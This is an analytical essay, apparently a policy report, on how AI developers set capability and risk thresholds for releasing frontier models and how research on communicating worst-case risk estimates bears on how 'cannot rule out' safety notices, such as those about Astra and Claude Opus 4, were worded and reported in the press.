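A capability threshold does not specify how much risk the developer will accept. Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that developers should also set risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a developer might decide that a model may not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a certain number of percentage points.

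Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries also have a middle range, where operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

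To apply a risk threshold to a flagged model, an assessor has to estimate how much risk a dangerous model would add after release. Suppose the limit is an added 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic attack per year, and a dangerous model would add 1 in 1,000. A flagged model with a 14% chance of being dangerous adds 1.4 in 10,000, over the limit. If the second test clears it, the added risk falls to 0.18 in 10,000, within the limit. But if a dangerous model would add only 1 in 10,000, even a model flagged by both tests would be within the limit.

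The last change concerns how attackers behave, which no test of the model can determine. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates for frontier AI are highly unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know about the models, and governments, which know about the likely attackers. A firm limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the final figure.

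They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) have similar doubts about risk estimates, which may give a wide range instead of a clear line for rare or new catastrophes. They still recommend setting "good, not perfect" limits now, with margins of safety, and erring on the side of safety where data are scarce.

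Even a rough risk threshold would make it easier to compare dangers. OpenAI's High thresholds for biology and cybersecurity may correspond to very different amounts of risk, and outsiders can't tell. A risk threshold would also make it easier to add up risks, whereas separate capability thresholds give a developer no total. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three.

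Agreeing on an acceptable level of risk would be hard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### Warning levels below the threshold

The highest capability thresholds describe a complete achievement, such as making a new biological weapon. To show that a model has crossed one, evaluators need evidence about every step, but they can conclude that it hasn't from a single doubtful step. Suppose making a weapon takes six steps, and evaluators are 90% sure that the model can help with each one, independently of the others. The chance that it can help with all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Despite strong evidence for each step, the evaluators could honestly report that they don't know whether the model has crossed the threshold.

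Anthropic was in a similar position in June 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons but added protections anyway. That may have been wise, but outsiders could not have predicted it from any rule, and another company could have cited the same finding and added no protections.

An intermediate warning level would tie a response to partial evidence that evaluators can collect. For example, a developer could commit to restricting access if a model halves the time novices need for one difficult laboratory step, or if experts no longer have to correct its advice on that step.

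Google DeepMind has moved in this direction. It already set alert thresholds below its critical levels. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to help it identify less extreme risks sooner, according to its updated announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

More levels also mean more false alarms, since a model may remove one obstacle and leave five others in place. An early level should therefore trigger a limited response, such as monitoring or a deeper test. A level with no fixed response gives the public more information but doesn't constrain the developer.

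### Limits that change after models reach them

A release limit is less effective if the developer changes it for each new model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with its safeguards in place, and to develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. The 2025 version replaced these fixed limits with requirements for adequate safeguards, and OpenAI released Astra under the new version.

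This doesn't prove that Astra would have failed the old rule, because the 2023 scores took safeguards into account and OpenAI has since stopped measuring models that way. The 2025 version also removed persuasion from the capabilities that can hold up a release. OpenAI said that the risks of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed a society-wide response.

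Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a limit, such as a test that turns out to be too easy or a laboratory trial showing that written scores overstate the danger. But a company about to release a valuable model also has a strong motive to find such reasons. Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing a limit in advance guards against this motivated reasoning. If a developer does revise a limit, it could publish the current model's result under both versions and apply the new one only to later models. Outsiders could then see whether the model had changed category because of new evidence or a new definition.

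### Rivals who do not wait

A delay protects people only from harm that would not have happened anyway. In the expected-cost rule, a rival's unprotected model raises *h*, the harm that remains when the developer holds back, and so reduces *L*. If *L* is 50 and *D* is 6, the developer should hold back any model with more than a 12% chance of being dangerous. If a rival's model would cause 70% of the same harm anyway, *L* falls to 15 and the break-even probability rises to 40%, so the developer should release a model that has been flagged once.

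OpenAI's marginal-risk clause follows this logic and lets the company relax its safeguards in such a case. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done. This requirement matters because, as Koessler and colleagues warn, companies that take into account what they *expect* rivals to do may all act recklessly, each partly because it expects the others to.

If two developers both followed OpenAI's rule of staying stricter than the rival, neither could use the other's standards as an excuse to drop below them. But one developer with no such rule could still lead the rest to lower their standards to just above its own. Small increases in risk also compound. If ten successive releases each raised the overall risk by 5%, which each developer might consider too little to matter, the total would rise by 63%.

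Anthropic gave a similar reason when it weakened its pause commitment in February 2026. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, the company argued in its revised policy that the world might end up less safe if one developer stopped while others kept releasing models without comparable safeguards. This is plausible if the cautious developer would otherwise have influenced the others or produced useful safety research. But every leading company can make this argument about itself, and outsiders can't easily check it.

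In November Anthropic nevertheless slowed down on its own. It delayed training its next model by six weeks and may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic described the training delay as a proactive decision, not a response to a security incident, so it is not an example of a test result triggering a delay. It does show that a leading company thought it could accept a limited delay without waiting for its rivals to agree.

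In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours slowing down, and believes a company at the front can lead others to adopt better practices, because job candidates, customers and the press reward such practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company racing to stay in front makes its rivals race too, and that even the best current practices are far from adequate.

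Amodei's larger proposal is legislation that would let regulators stop the training or deployment of models that don't meet safety requirements. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A rule that bound every developer in a country would restore much of the value of a delay, because domestic rivals could not release a similar model in the meantime. It would not bind developers elsewhere, which is why Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety.

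### Who has to prove what

While a flag remains unresolved, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Raman and colleagues recommend an "affirmative safety" approach, in which developers must show that a model is safe, as US law requires for pesticide residues in food. The argument for this approach is that the developer knows most about the model, profits from releasing it and can afford the tests. It is hard to decide how much proof to require. If a developer had to show that the chance of danger was below 0.1%, it could not release any model in the example, including the 67 that passed the screen.

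Others would require critics to show that a model is dangerous before anyone restricts it. This rule suits people who think dangerous models are rare, delays are expensive and developers can correct mistakes quickly. But the developer controls the evidence critics would need, and the clearest proof of danger might be a successful attack.

The expected-cost rule sets no fixed burden of proof for either side. The greater the possible loss from release, the stronger the evidence of safety must be. Whoever estimates the losses from release and from delay therefore largely determines the decision. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limits, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

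Once a model reaches a relevant critical level, Google DeepMind requires, before any external launch, a detailed analysis showing how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. This requirement leaves open who must prove that the model has reached that level, and an unresolved flag does not establish whether it has.

The burden of proof could instead depend on how the developer wants to release the model. A developer that wants to publish a flagged model's weights should have to show that the model is safe, because published weights can never be taken back. A developer that wants only to offer the model to vetted users under close monitoring could reasonably do so while the tests continue, provided it has shown that it can detect misuse and cut off access in time.

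## What research shows about telling the public of worst-case estimates

When a regulator restricts a product because a cautious screen has flagged it, the announcement may contain four statements that people easily confuse:

- The product can cause harm, so a hazard exists.
- The risk is at most X.
- Our best estimate of the risk is Y.
- We are restricting the product as a precaution.

Suppose a chemical causes tumours in rats, and the regulator has restricted it until better data arrive. Its lifetime cancer risk is at most 1 in 1,000, and the best estimate is 1 in 200,000. In a city of a million people, the upper bound corresponds to 1,000 cancers and the best estimate to 5. Someone who hears only that the chemical causes tumours and that the regulator has acted can't tell which number is closer to the truth.

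### The 1987 pesticide estimates

*Estimates of Dietary Oncogenic Risks*, a chapter of a 1987 report by the US National Research Council, gave upper-bound cancer risks for 28 pesticides. The Council's committee made the same worst-case assumptions about residues as the EPA's first tier for food, and assumed 70 years of exposure. The weedkiller linuron had the highest estimate, about 1.5 extra cancers per 1,000 people. The 28 estimates added up to 5.8 per 1,000.

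In a country of about 240 million people, 5.8 per 1,000 would mean 1.4 million cancers over 70 years, or 20,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the result isn't a forecast. The committee warned in a footnote that the total was only a benchmark for comparing policies and did not represent the risk to individuals. It also noted that Americans already had about a 25% chance of developing cancer, and that an added risk of 1 in 1,000 would raise that to 25.1%.

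Ten years later, Gold, Stern and colleagues (1997), in *Pesticide residues in food*, examined why the Council's estimates were so much higher than their own. The two groups largely agreed on how potent the pesticides were in animals, but they used very different figures for exposure. Gold and colleagues used the average residues that the US Food and Drug Administration had measured in people's diets. They estimated a risk below 1 in a million for each of the 10 pesticides with adequate data, whereas the Council had put 23 of its 28 above that level. Their estimate for linuron was about 1 in 8 million, compared with the Council's estimate of about 1 in 660.

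The Council had estimated the risk if residues were as high as the law allowed, and Gold and colleagues had estimated the risk from an average diet. Neither figure is wrong for the situation it describes, although an average reveals little about the risk to people with unusual diets. But a newspaper reader who saw only "cancer risk from linuron" could not have known which situation the number described.

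Worst-case estimates also affect how people understand the benefits of regulation. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported the Council's view that a new legal standard would "virtually eliminate" the potential risks the Council had estimated. If those estimates were thousands of times too high, the new standard would prevent very few cancers.

### Hazard ratings that people read as risks

The 1987 report also listed the EPA's cancer rating for each pesticide, which reflects only how strong the evidence is that the pesticide could cause cancer, not how large the risk is. Linuron and glyphosate, both weedkillers, were rated "possible" human carcinogens, but linuron's estimated risk was about 5,600 times glyphosate's. Alachlor had a more worrying rating, "probable" human carcinogen, yet its estimated risk was only about a sixtieth of linuron's.

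The EPA had adapted its system from that of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), whose ratings have caused the same confusion. In 2015 IARC rated glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" and processed meat as carcinogenic to humans, the category that also includes tobacco smoking. Many people took the processed meat rating to mean that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes. IARC had concluded only that there was convincing evidence that both cause cancer.

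### The dispute over Alar

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that American growers used to make apples look better and last longer. In February 1989 the EPA proposed to ban it, citing "an inescapable and direct" link to cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The agency estimated that lifetime exposure could harm 5 in every 100,000 people, but did not consider this risk high enough for emergency action. The newspaper described the five cases as deaths, while Education Week (1989) described them as cancers, which is what such estimates usually count.

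The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, then published a much higher estimate for children. According to HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, which defends the group, NRDC expected 250 cancers per million exposed children. *Alar in Fruit* (Zeise, Painter and colleagues, 1991) gives NRDC's estimate for preschool children as nearly 1 in 1,000, about four times as high. The public also heard several figures from the EPA.

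| Source of the estimate | People exposed | Period of exposure | Cancers per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Whole population | 70 years | About 50 |
| EPA | Adults | 18 months | 1 |
| EPA | Children | 18 months | 9 |
| NRDC | Children | Childhood | 250, or nearly 1,000 |

The EPA's two figures for adults are consistent, because 18 months is about a fiftieth of 70 years. But a parent who compared NRDC's 250 with the EPA's 9 would have thought the experts disagreed by a factor of 28, when part of the gap came from different lengths of exposure. HuffPost compares NRDC's figure with the EPA's lifetime estimate and finds about a fivefold difference. It adds that NRDC had criticised the EPA's calculation for treating everyone as an adult.

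The authorities then tried to reassure the public with a joint statement. Education Week quoted an official whose school system, which served about 13 million apples a year, had banned them. He would not lift the ban until the authorities assured him that children were not at risk. He wondered whether the EPA had been wrong or he had been "misinterpreting what a serious risk of cancer it could be".

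The government had also emphasised how few apples growers treated with Alar, but it had underestimated the share. The Los Angeles Times article *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical* reported the EPA's concession that growers might have treated as much as 15% of the crop, not 4%. The correction nearly quadrupled the estimate of average exposure. When officials refine an estimate downwards, people may suspect them of playing down the danger, and an error like this one appears to confirm that suspicion.

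The EPA eventually ended Alar's use on food. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA to Phase Out Alar Use in Apples by June, 1991*, the agency said that new data confirmed an unacceptable cancer risk over a lifetime, but that the chemical posed no significant short-term risk. This distinction explains why the agency banned Alar without seizing apples already in the shops. Zeise and colleagues showed that some plausible estimates, based on reasonable but cautious assumptions, were higher than both the EPA's and NRDC's, so even the campaigners' alarming figure was not a true upper bound.

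### Whether people understand "as low as zero"

The EPA's 1986 guidelines on cancer risk included a caveat, which became standard, that the true risk is unknown and may be as low as zero. The usual method of extrapolating from animals gives an upper limit on the risk but can't establish that there is any risk at low doses.

Officials hoped that explaining such uncertainties would increase public confidence, but hardly anyone had tested whether it did. In *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, Johnson and Slovic (1994) gave people in Eugene, Oregon, one invented news story each about a cancer risk and asked what they thought of the risk and of the EPA.

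The first experiment, with 272 people, came closest to testing the caveat. Some stories gave a single estimate, and others added that the true risk could be as low as a tenth of it, a thousandth of it, or zero. These additions had no significant effect on how people rated the risk or the agency. However, many readers had not taken them in. About one in six said the story had not stated the risk. Among those who noticed the risk and had read a single estimate, more than half thought the story had given a range.

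In the next experiment, 180 people read clearer stories, some with a simple graphic. The range now ran from zero to ten times the main estimate. Johnson and Slovic separately analysed the 92 people who correctly recalled whether they had read a single number or a range.

| Response | Read a single number | Read a range |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the risk as high | 14% | 34% |
| Were somewhat or very worried | 58% | 73% |
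| Rated the information as uncertain | 28% | 54% |

The increase in concern may have been reasonable, because people who read the range knew that the risk might be 1 in 100, while those who read only "1 in 1,000" had no reason to consider anything worse. The analysis left out nearly half the participants. Those who correctly recalled a range may have differed in other ways from those who correctly recalled a single number, so the range may not have caused the whole difference in concern.

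Discussions with two small groups suggested why the lower end of the range did little to reassure people. Many members focused on 1 in 100. One ignored zero because officials "wouldn't have reported it if there was zero risk". Another combined a statement about hazard with one about risk, objecting that the EPA had said the chemical caused cancer and now couldn't say whether there was any risk. One suggestion was to leave out zero and say "we could be wrong" instead.

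Group members also tended to see the range as a sign of honesty but not of competence, and one called the EPA "honest imbeciles". In the second experiment, 66% of those who recognised the range said it made the agency seem more honest, and 34% said it made the agency seem less competent.

In a final experiment with 217 people, Johnson and Slovic set the story in Eugene and tried to make the explanation more helpful by saying why the estimate was uncertain and that uncertainty is normal in science. The range had no significant effect on people's views of the EPA's honesty or competence, although in one analysis people who read it still rated the risk as higher. Participants' general attitudes to government and the environment mattered much more than the range did.

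Later studies had mixed results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes a follow-up in which equal numbers of participants agreed and disagreed that a range made the government seem honest. A re-analysis of several studies found that 25% to 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

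People may also find reassuring numbers less credible than alarming ones. In Johnson and Slovic's first experiment, readers thought the agency was more honest when it estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000 than when it estimated 1 in a million. A regulator that refines an estimate downwards may therefore have to explain the new figure more carefully than the old one.

### Whether precautions make people more worried

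Officials sometimes take precautions partly to calm the public. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether this works for the electromagnetic fields of mobile phones and their masts. They randomly assigned 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck to read one of eight short texts. All the texts said that an international commission considered existing limits adequate to protect the public. Most also described a precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools or tightening the limits tenfold.

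People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not. The effect was statistically significant but small, with differences between the texts explaining only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. In a second experiment, 84 people read texts with or without a proposal to involve residents in choosing sites for masts. The proposal reduced trust that the authorities were protecting public health. It had no significant effect on how threatened people felt, but an experiment with so few participants could easily have missed a small effect.

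Some texts in both experiments also included a sentence saying that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient. This made no significant difference to any of the answers. The authorities' actions seem to have influenced people more than the scientists' reported doubts, although the sentence may have been too weak to have an effect.

People can reasonably become more concerned when they learn of a precaution. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the masts are harmful, and that officials take precautions in 80% of harmful cases and 40% of harmless ones. Learning of a precaution should then raise their estimate to about 18%. Their estimate will rise too far only if they exaggerate how much more often officials act when a danger is real. Officials could help by explaining in the announcement how readily they take such steps and what evidence prompted this one.

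*Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (2018) reports that most later experiments also found that news of precautions increases perceived risk. But it also cites a study in which people became more worried after reading any brochure about electromagnetic fields, even a purely technical one. This result may conflict less with Wiedemann and Schütz's than it seems to, because the brochure study compared people's answers before and after reading, which measures the effect of raising the subject at all. Wiedemann and Schütz gave everyone a text on the subject and measured the extra effect of mentioning a precaution.

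The wording of their texts may have contributed to the effect, because telling people that the limits are adequate and then recommending further protection can sound inconsistent. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) tested a more consistent message and an explanation of how well the precautions worked. Neither change made people less worried. The original effect did not reappear either, so it may depend on the audience, the precaution or how researchers ask about risk.

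### Numbers, words and trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces the public's trust, as communicators often fear. It reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read short news texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration, with the uncertainty expressed either in words or as a numerical range. Ranges reduced trust only slightly, while vaguer statements in words reduced it more. People's existing beliefs influenced whether they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

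Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, similarly found that giving a numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. Their survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics had 10,519 participants.

These results look more encouraging than those from Eugene, but participants were judging different kinds of estimates. A statistic about unemployment or infections comes from counting or sampling, and the range around it is usually narrow. Johnson and Slovic's range ran from no risk to ten times the main estimate, and it concerned a danger to the reader. An agency that can only say the risk is "between nothing and 1 in 100" may well seem less competent than one that is unsure about the last digit of a statistic.

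In a 2020 review, Gustafson and Rice found that uncertainty tended to have negative effects on audiences when it was presented as disagreement among experts, but neutral or positive effects when it was presented as error ranges or probabilities. That may help explain why the Alar dispute was so damaging, since the public saw an agency and a campaign group defending different numbers. If the two had published one range and explained which assumptions produced each end, the same uncertainty might have caused less alarm.

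Education may also affect how people respond. The 2019 review describes discussions in which women saw a graph of how much breast screening reduces deaths. The range around the estimate confused women in the less-educated groups and reduced their trust, while women in the more-educated groups generally wanted to see it. Johnson and Slovic's participants were well educated, yet a substantial minority misread the study's stories. A range that experts find clear may therefore need a plain explanation beside it.

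Experiments on conflicting risk estimates suggest that a typical person gives a little extra weight to the worst figure, but that some people consider only the most alarming figure or only the most reassuring one. People also tend to perceive a higher risk when the unfavourable evidence comes last. Presenting a best estimate and then the worst case may therefore worry an audience more than presenting the same numbers in the opposite order.

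### False alarms and the credibility of warnings

People may stop responding to warnings that repeatedly turn out to be false alarms, which is a problem for any cautious screen. Suppose six out of seven flagged products are safe, as in the earlier example of 100 AI models. The chance that the first three flags are all false alarms is (6/7)³, or about 63%. For the first five, it is about 46%. The public could easily conclude that the screen is useless before it catches anything dangerous, even if it is working as designed.

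Weather forecasters have the same problem with rare storms. In laboratory experiments based on real weather decisions, non-experts generally made better choices when forecasts included an estimate of uncertainty, although the best way to express it varied with the situation. A forecaster who says a storm will come is wrong if it doesn't, whereas a forecast of a 1 in 7 chance means people should expect no storm most of the time.

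Screening results are harder to judge than storm warnings. Everyone can see whether a storm arrived, but when a regulator restricts a flagged product and nobody gets hurt, people can't tell whether the product was safe or the restriction worked. They may dismiss a correct flag as a false alarm, or credit a restriction that wasn't needed. The regulator can reduce this confusion by publishing the result of the refined assessment, including when it clears the product.

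### Wording a screening result

These findings support making a specific announcement rather than a general warning. A regulator might say that a quick check using deliberately pessimistic assumptions could not clear a pesticide, but put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 1,000. It could then give its best estimate of 1 in 200,000, explain that it is restricting the pesticide until a fuller study is complete, and say what result would lead it to lift the restriction.

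An announcement of this kind tells people what the upper bound assumes and keeps it separate from the best estimate. It avoids relying on the phrase "the risk may be zero", which some readers in Johnson and Slovic's research ignored or took as a sign of incompetence. The regulator should use the same population and period for both figures, so that people don't have to compare 18 months with a lifetime, as they did with Alar. It should also test the text on ordinary readers, since even Johnson and Slovic's revised stories left many people unsure whether they had read one number or a range.

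No experiment has established that this exact wording works best, and it may be hard to use for rare catastrophes. An assessor who has never observed a particular kind of disaster may have no credible best estimate to give, and publishing a weak one could mislead people more than admitting there is none. The assessor could still describe the evidence, the missing information and the reason for acting, but people might respond with less trust, as they do to other vague statements of uncertainty.

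The experiments concerned fairly ordinary subjects, such as cancer from drinking water, phone masts and official statistics. People may respond differently to a tiny chance of thousands of deaths, especially if an attacker would cause the harm. Most experiments measured opinions soon after people read a single text, rather than what they believed or did after months of repeated warnings.

None of these experiments tested how people interpret the statement that a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. Researchers could give different groups that phrase, an upper bound, or a full explanation of the screen, and ask each group how likely it thinks the danger is. They would need about 70 people in each group to detect a difference as large as the one between 14% and 34% in Johnson and Slovic's second experiment, and about 240 to detect a difference half that size.

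## How AI screening results have been announced and reported

Developers have already published several notices saying they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, and journalists have had to shorten these for headlines. Nobody has yet tested how readers understand the phrase.

### What the notices contained

OpenAI's notice of 7 August 2026 about Astra is about a page long. The company defined its Critical level in full and listed five steps it was taking or planned to take. It described the evidence only as expert assessments and "strong enough performance" in preliminary evaluations. It named no tests, gave no scores, and did not say how likely Astra was to be Critical or what result would settle the question.

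OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, was a forecast rather than a screening result. OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach High capability but gave no date or probability. It acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone might make a biological weapon. It didn't list these assumptions, though it described access to laboratories and materials as a barrier that was "not absolute".

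A month later OpenAI announced that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it was taking a "precautionary approach". Three weeks later, it used almost the same sentence for GPT-5. The sentence would be true whether the company thought the chance of this was 5% or 80%, so readers of both notices could not tell whether the evidence had become stronger.

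*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic's notice about Claude Opus 4, said the company "could not rule out the need" for stricter safeguards. This wording partly reflects Anthropic's own policy, which required those safeguards unless the company had determined that the model was far enough below the capability threshold. Anthropic reported "clearly superior performance" compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and said some outside testers had found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. It also warned that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the threshold.

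These notices differed in what they disclosed, but none gave a probability that the model had crossed the threshold or a best estimate of how much it would help an attacker.

| Notice | Test results | Assumptions | What would change the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | In words, with scores in a separate model report | Some, for example that an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly over a long period | A conclusion that the model was below the threshold, but no particular score |
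| OpenAI's biology forecast, June 2025 | None | Acknowledged but not listed | Not stated |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | In the system cards | Not stated with the classification | Not stated with the classification |
| Astra, August 2026 | None | Not stated | Not stated |

In the post that accompanied its report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections*, Anthropic explained that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave a more vivid account in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said that someone could try to synthesise a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". Anthropic had deliberately left the threats it considered most important out of its report, to avoid encouraging anyone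 to attempt them. Kaplan's example may not have been one of those threats, but the interview gave readers a much more concrete idea of the danger than the report did.

### How journalists reported the August notice

On 4 December 2026, a search of a news index for "OpenAI Astra reaches Critical cyber level pauses development" returned ten results dated from 7 August. Eight of the headlines were:

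- 7 August: Constantin of The Next Web, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*
- 8 August: The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*
- 8 August: iClarified, *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause*
- 8 August: Techlusive, *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests*
- By 8 August: Mint, *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*
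- By 8 August: Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI To Slow Down Astra Model Release Over 'Critical' Cyber Capabilities*
- 10 August: Chen of Engadget, *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns*
- 11 August: Muncaster of Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*

Five of the eight headlines mention the slowdown but not the level. Two use the word "critical" without indicating that the finding was preliminary. iClarified announced that Astra had hit the threshold, more than three weeks before OpenAI reached that conclusion. None of the eight indicates that OpenAI was unsure. However, the sample is small, and including "reaches Critical" in the search may have favoured headlines like iClarified's.

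The articles were generally more careful. iClarified's own summary, for instance, contained the phrase "cannot rule out". Techlusive reported that Astra had "reached" the threshold and, a paragraph later, that OpenAI couldn't rule this out. Engadget's summary kept the uncertainty but named Meta as the developer.

Other outlets conveyed the uncertainty with a single word in the headline, as in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) gave the clearest explanation, telling readers that OpenAI was no longer confident that Astra was below its highest category. The phrase "hits the threshold" instead presents this loss of confidence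 as a fact about Astra.

OpenAI gave the story to Axios first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted the phrase "cannot rule out" but called "critical" a "designation" that had prompted the company to act. A reader could easily infer that OpenAI had already designated Astra as Critical.

Journalists also treated capability as risk, much as newspaper readers did with cancer ratings. In June 2025 OpenAI forecast that its upcoming models would reach "High" capability in biology, and Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) described this as a high level of risk. The next month, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) was more definite in its headline than in its first sentence, which said the model "might" raise the risk. OpenAI had added safeguards to the model to keep its greater capability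 from greatly increasing the risk.

### Whether the September confirmation was news

Between the August warning and the September finding, OpenAI said Astra "may meet" the threshold. When it confirmed the finding on 1 September, it mentioned its earlier assessment in the first sentence and published test results it had not included in August.

Journalists reported the confirmation as a new determination, but only some connected it to the earlier warning. Axios noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI had said the previous month that Astra "could meet" the threshold. Reuters did not mention the August warning in its report, which Claims Journal reprinted as *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026). All three main headlines, including Fortune's (2026), were about limits on the model, not the confirmation.

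Someone who had seen only iClarified's August headline would have found nothing new in the September finding. Reuters did not mention that OpenAI had warned of it 25 days earlier. Even someone who saw both would not have learned that further testing had confirmed a preliminary flag. People can't judge how far to trust a screen's later warnings unless they hear how its earlier flags turned out.

### The criticism that warnings are advertising

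A company that warns its model may be extremely dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the model is extremely capable. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a broader version of this criticism in *The AI Con*, arguing that predictions of AI catastrophe and promises of AI utopia both exaggerate what the technology can do. Boaz Barak of OpenAI acknowledged a related doubt when the company released ChatGPT agent. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes him as writing that some people might think the biological risk "is not real" and models only provide what a search would find.

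The notices themselves lend some support to the criticism. In its public warning about ChatGPT agent, OpenAI boasted that the model had its "most comprehensive safety stack to date". *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary from AI Lab Watch, found that the model performed much like o3 and other earlier models on OpenAI's tests. The new "High" label therefore suggested a bigger advance than the scores did.

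OpenAI's researchers defended the label as a reason to add safeguards rather than a claim about what the model had been shown to do. Keren Gu, for example, told Fortune that the company had activated the safeguards even though it lacked definitive evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* called the classification a "significant step". The Initiative is a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats.

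The strongest evidence that the warnings were not purely promotional is that OpenAI delayed Astra and released it with safeguards that it expected to cause more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately wanted. Asianet Newsable also reported that small investors' sentiment towards OpenAI on the discussion site Stocktwits was "bearish" after the August notice, although posts there are weak evidence of how the warning affected the company's value. Even so, a company can sincerely believe a warning and also welcome the attention it brings.

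If developers issued warnings partly for publicity, the warnings would be less informative but not worthless. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous and a developer warns about 90% of them. If it also warns about 20% of safe models, a model that gets a warning has a 33% chance of being dangerous. If it warns about 60% of safe models because it hopes for publicity, the chance is only 14%. Outsiders can't calculate the real figure, because developers don't publish how often their warnings turn out to be wrong.

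### The criticism that guarded wording hides the danger

Others worry that developers disclose too little or act too late. Jeffrey Ladish, who heads Palisade Research, told The Wall Street Journal that the Hugging Face incident should have led to an earlier pause in work on Astra, according to Techlusive. Ali (2026) objected in *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private* that OpenAI had not published key test results. AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI had said nothing about misalignment in ChatGPT agent, and that any claim to have met the company's High security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

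OpenAI explained in August that it wanted to be transparent about a "potential shift in capabilities" while it continued to test. It published the notice the day after reaching its conclusion, so it may not have had results ready to publish. Waiting for better evidence would have kept the public uninformed for longer. The September notice addressed part of Ali's objection, although outsiders still could not reproduce the tests.

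"Cannot rule out" proved too mild for Astra, which OpenAI later confirmed was Critical. The biological warnings of 2025 used similarly guarded language, but closer study did not confirm them. The main weakness of this wording is that it covers such different situations. If developers gave even a rough probability and explained where it came from, critics on both sides could check whether a developer habitually exaggerates or understates the danger.

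### The STREAM reporting standard

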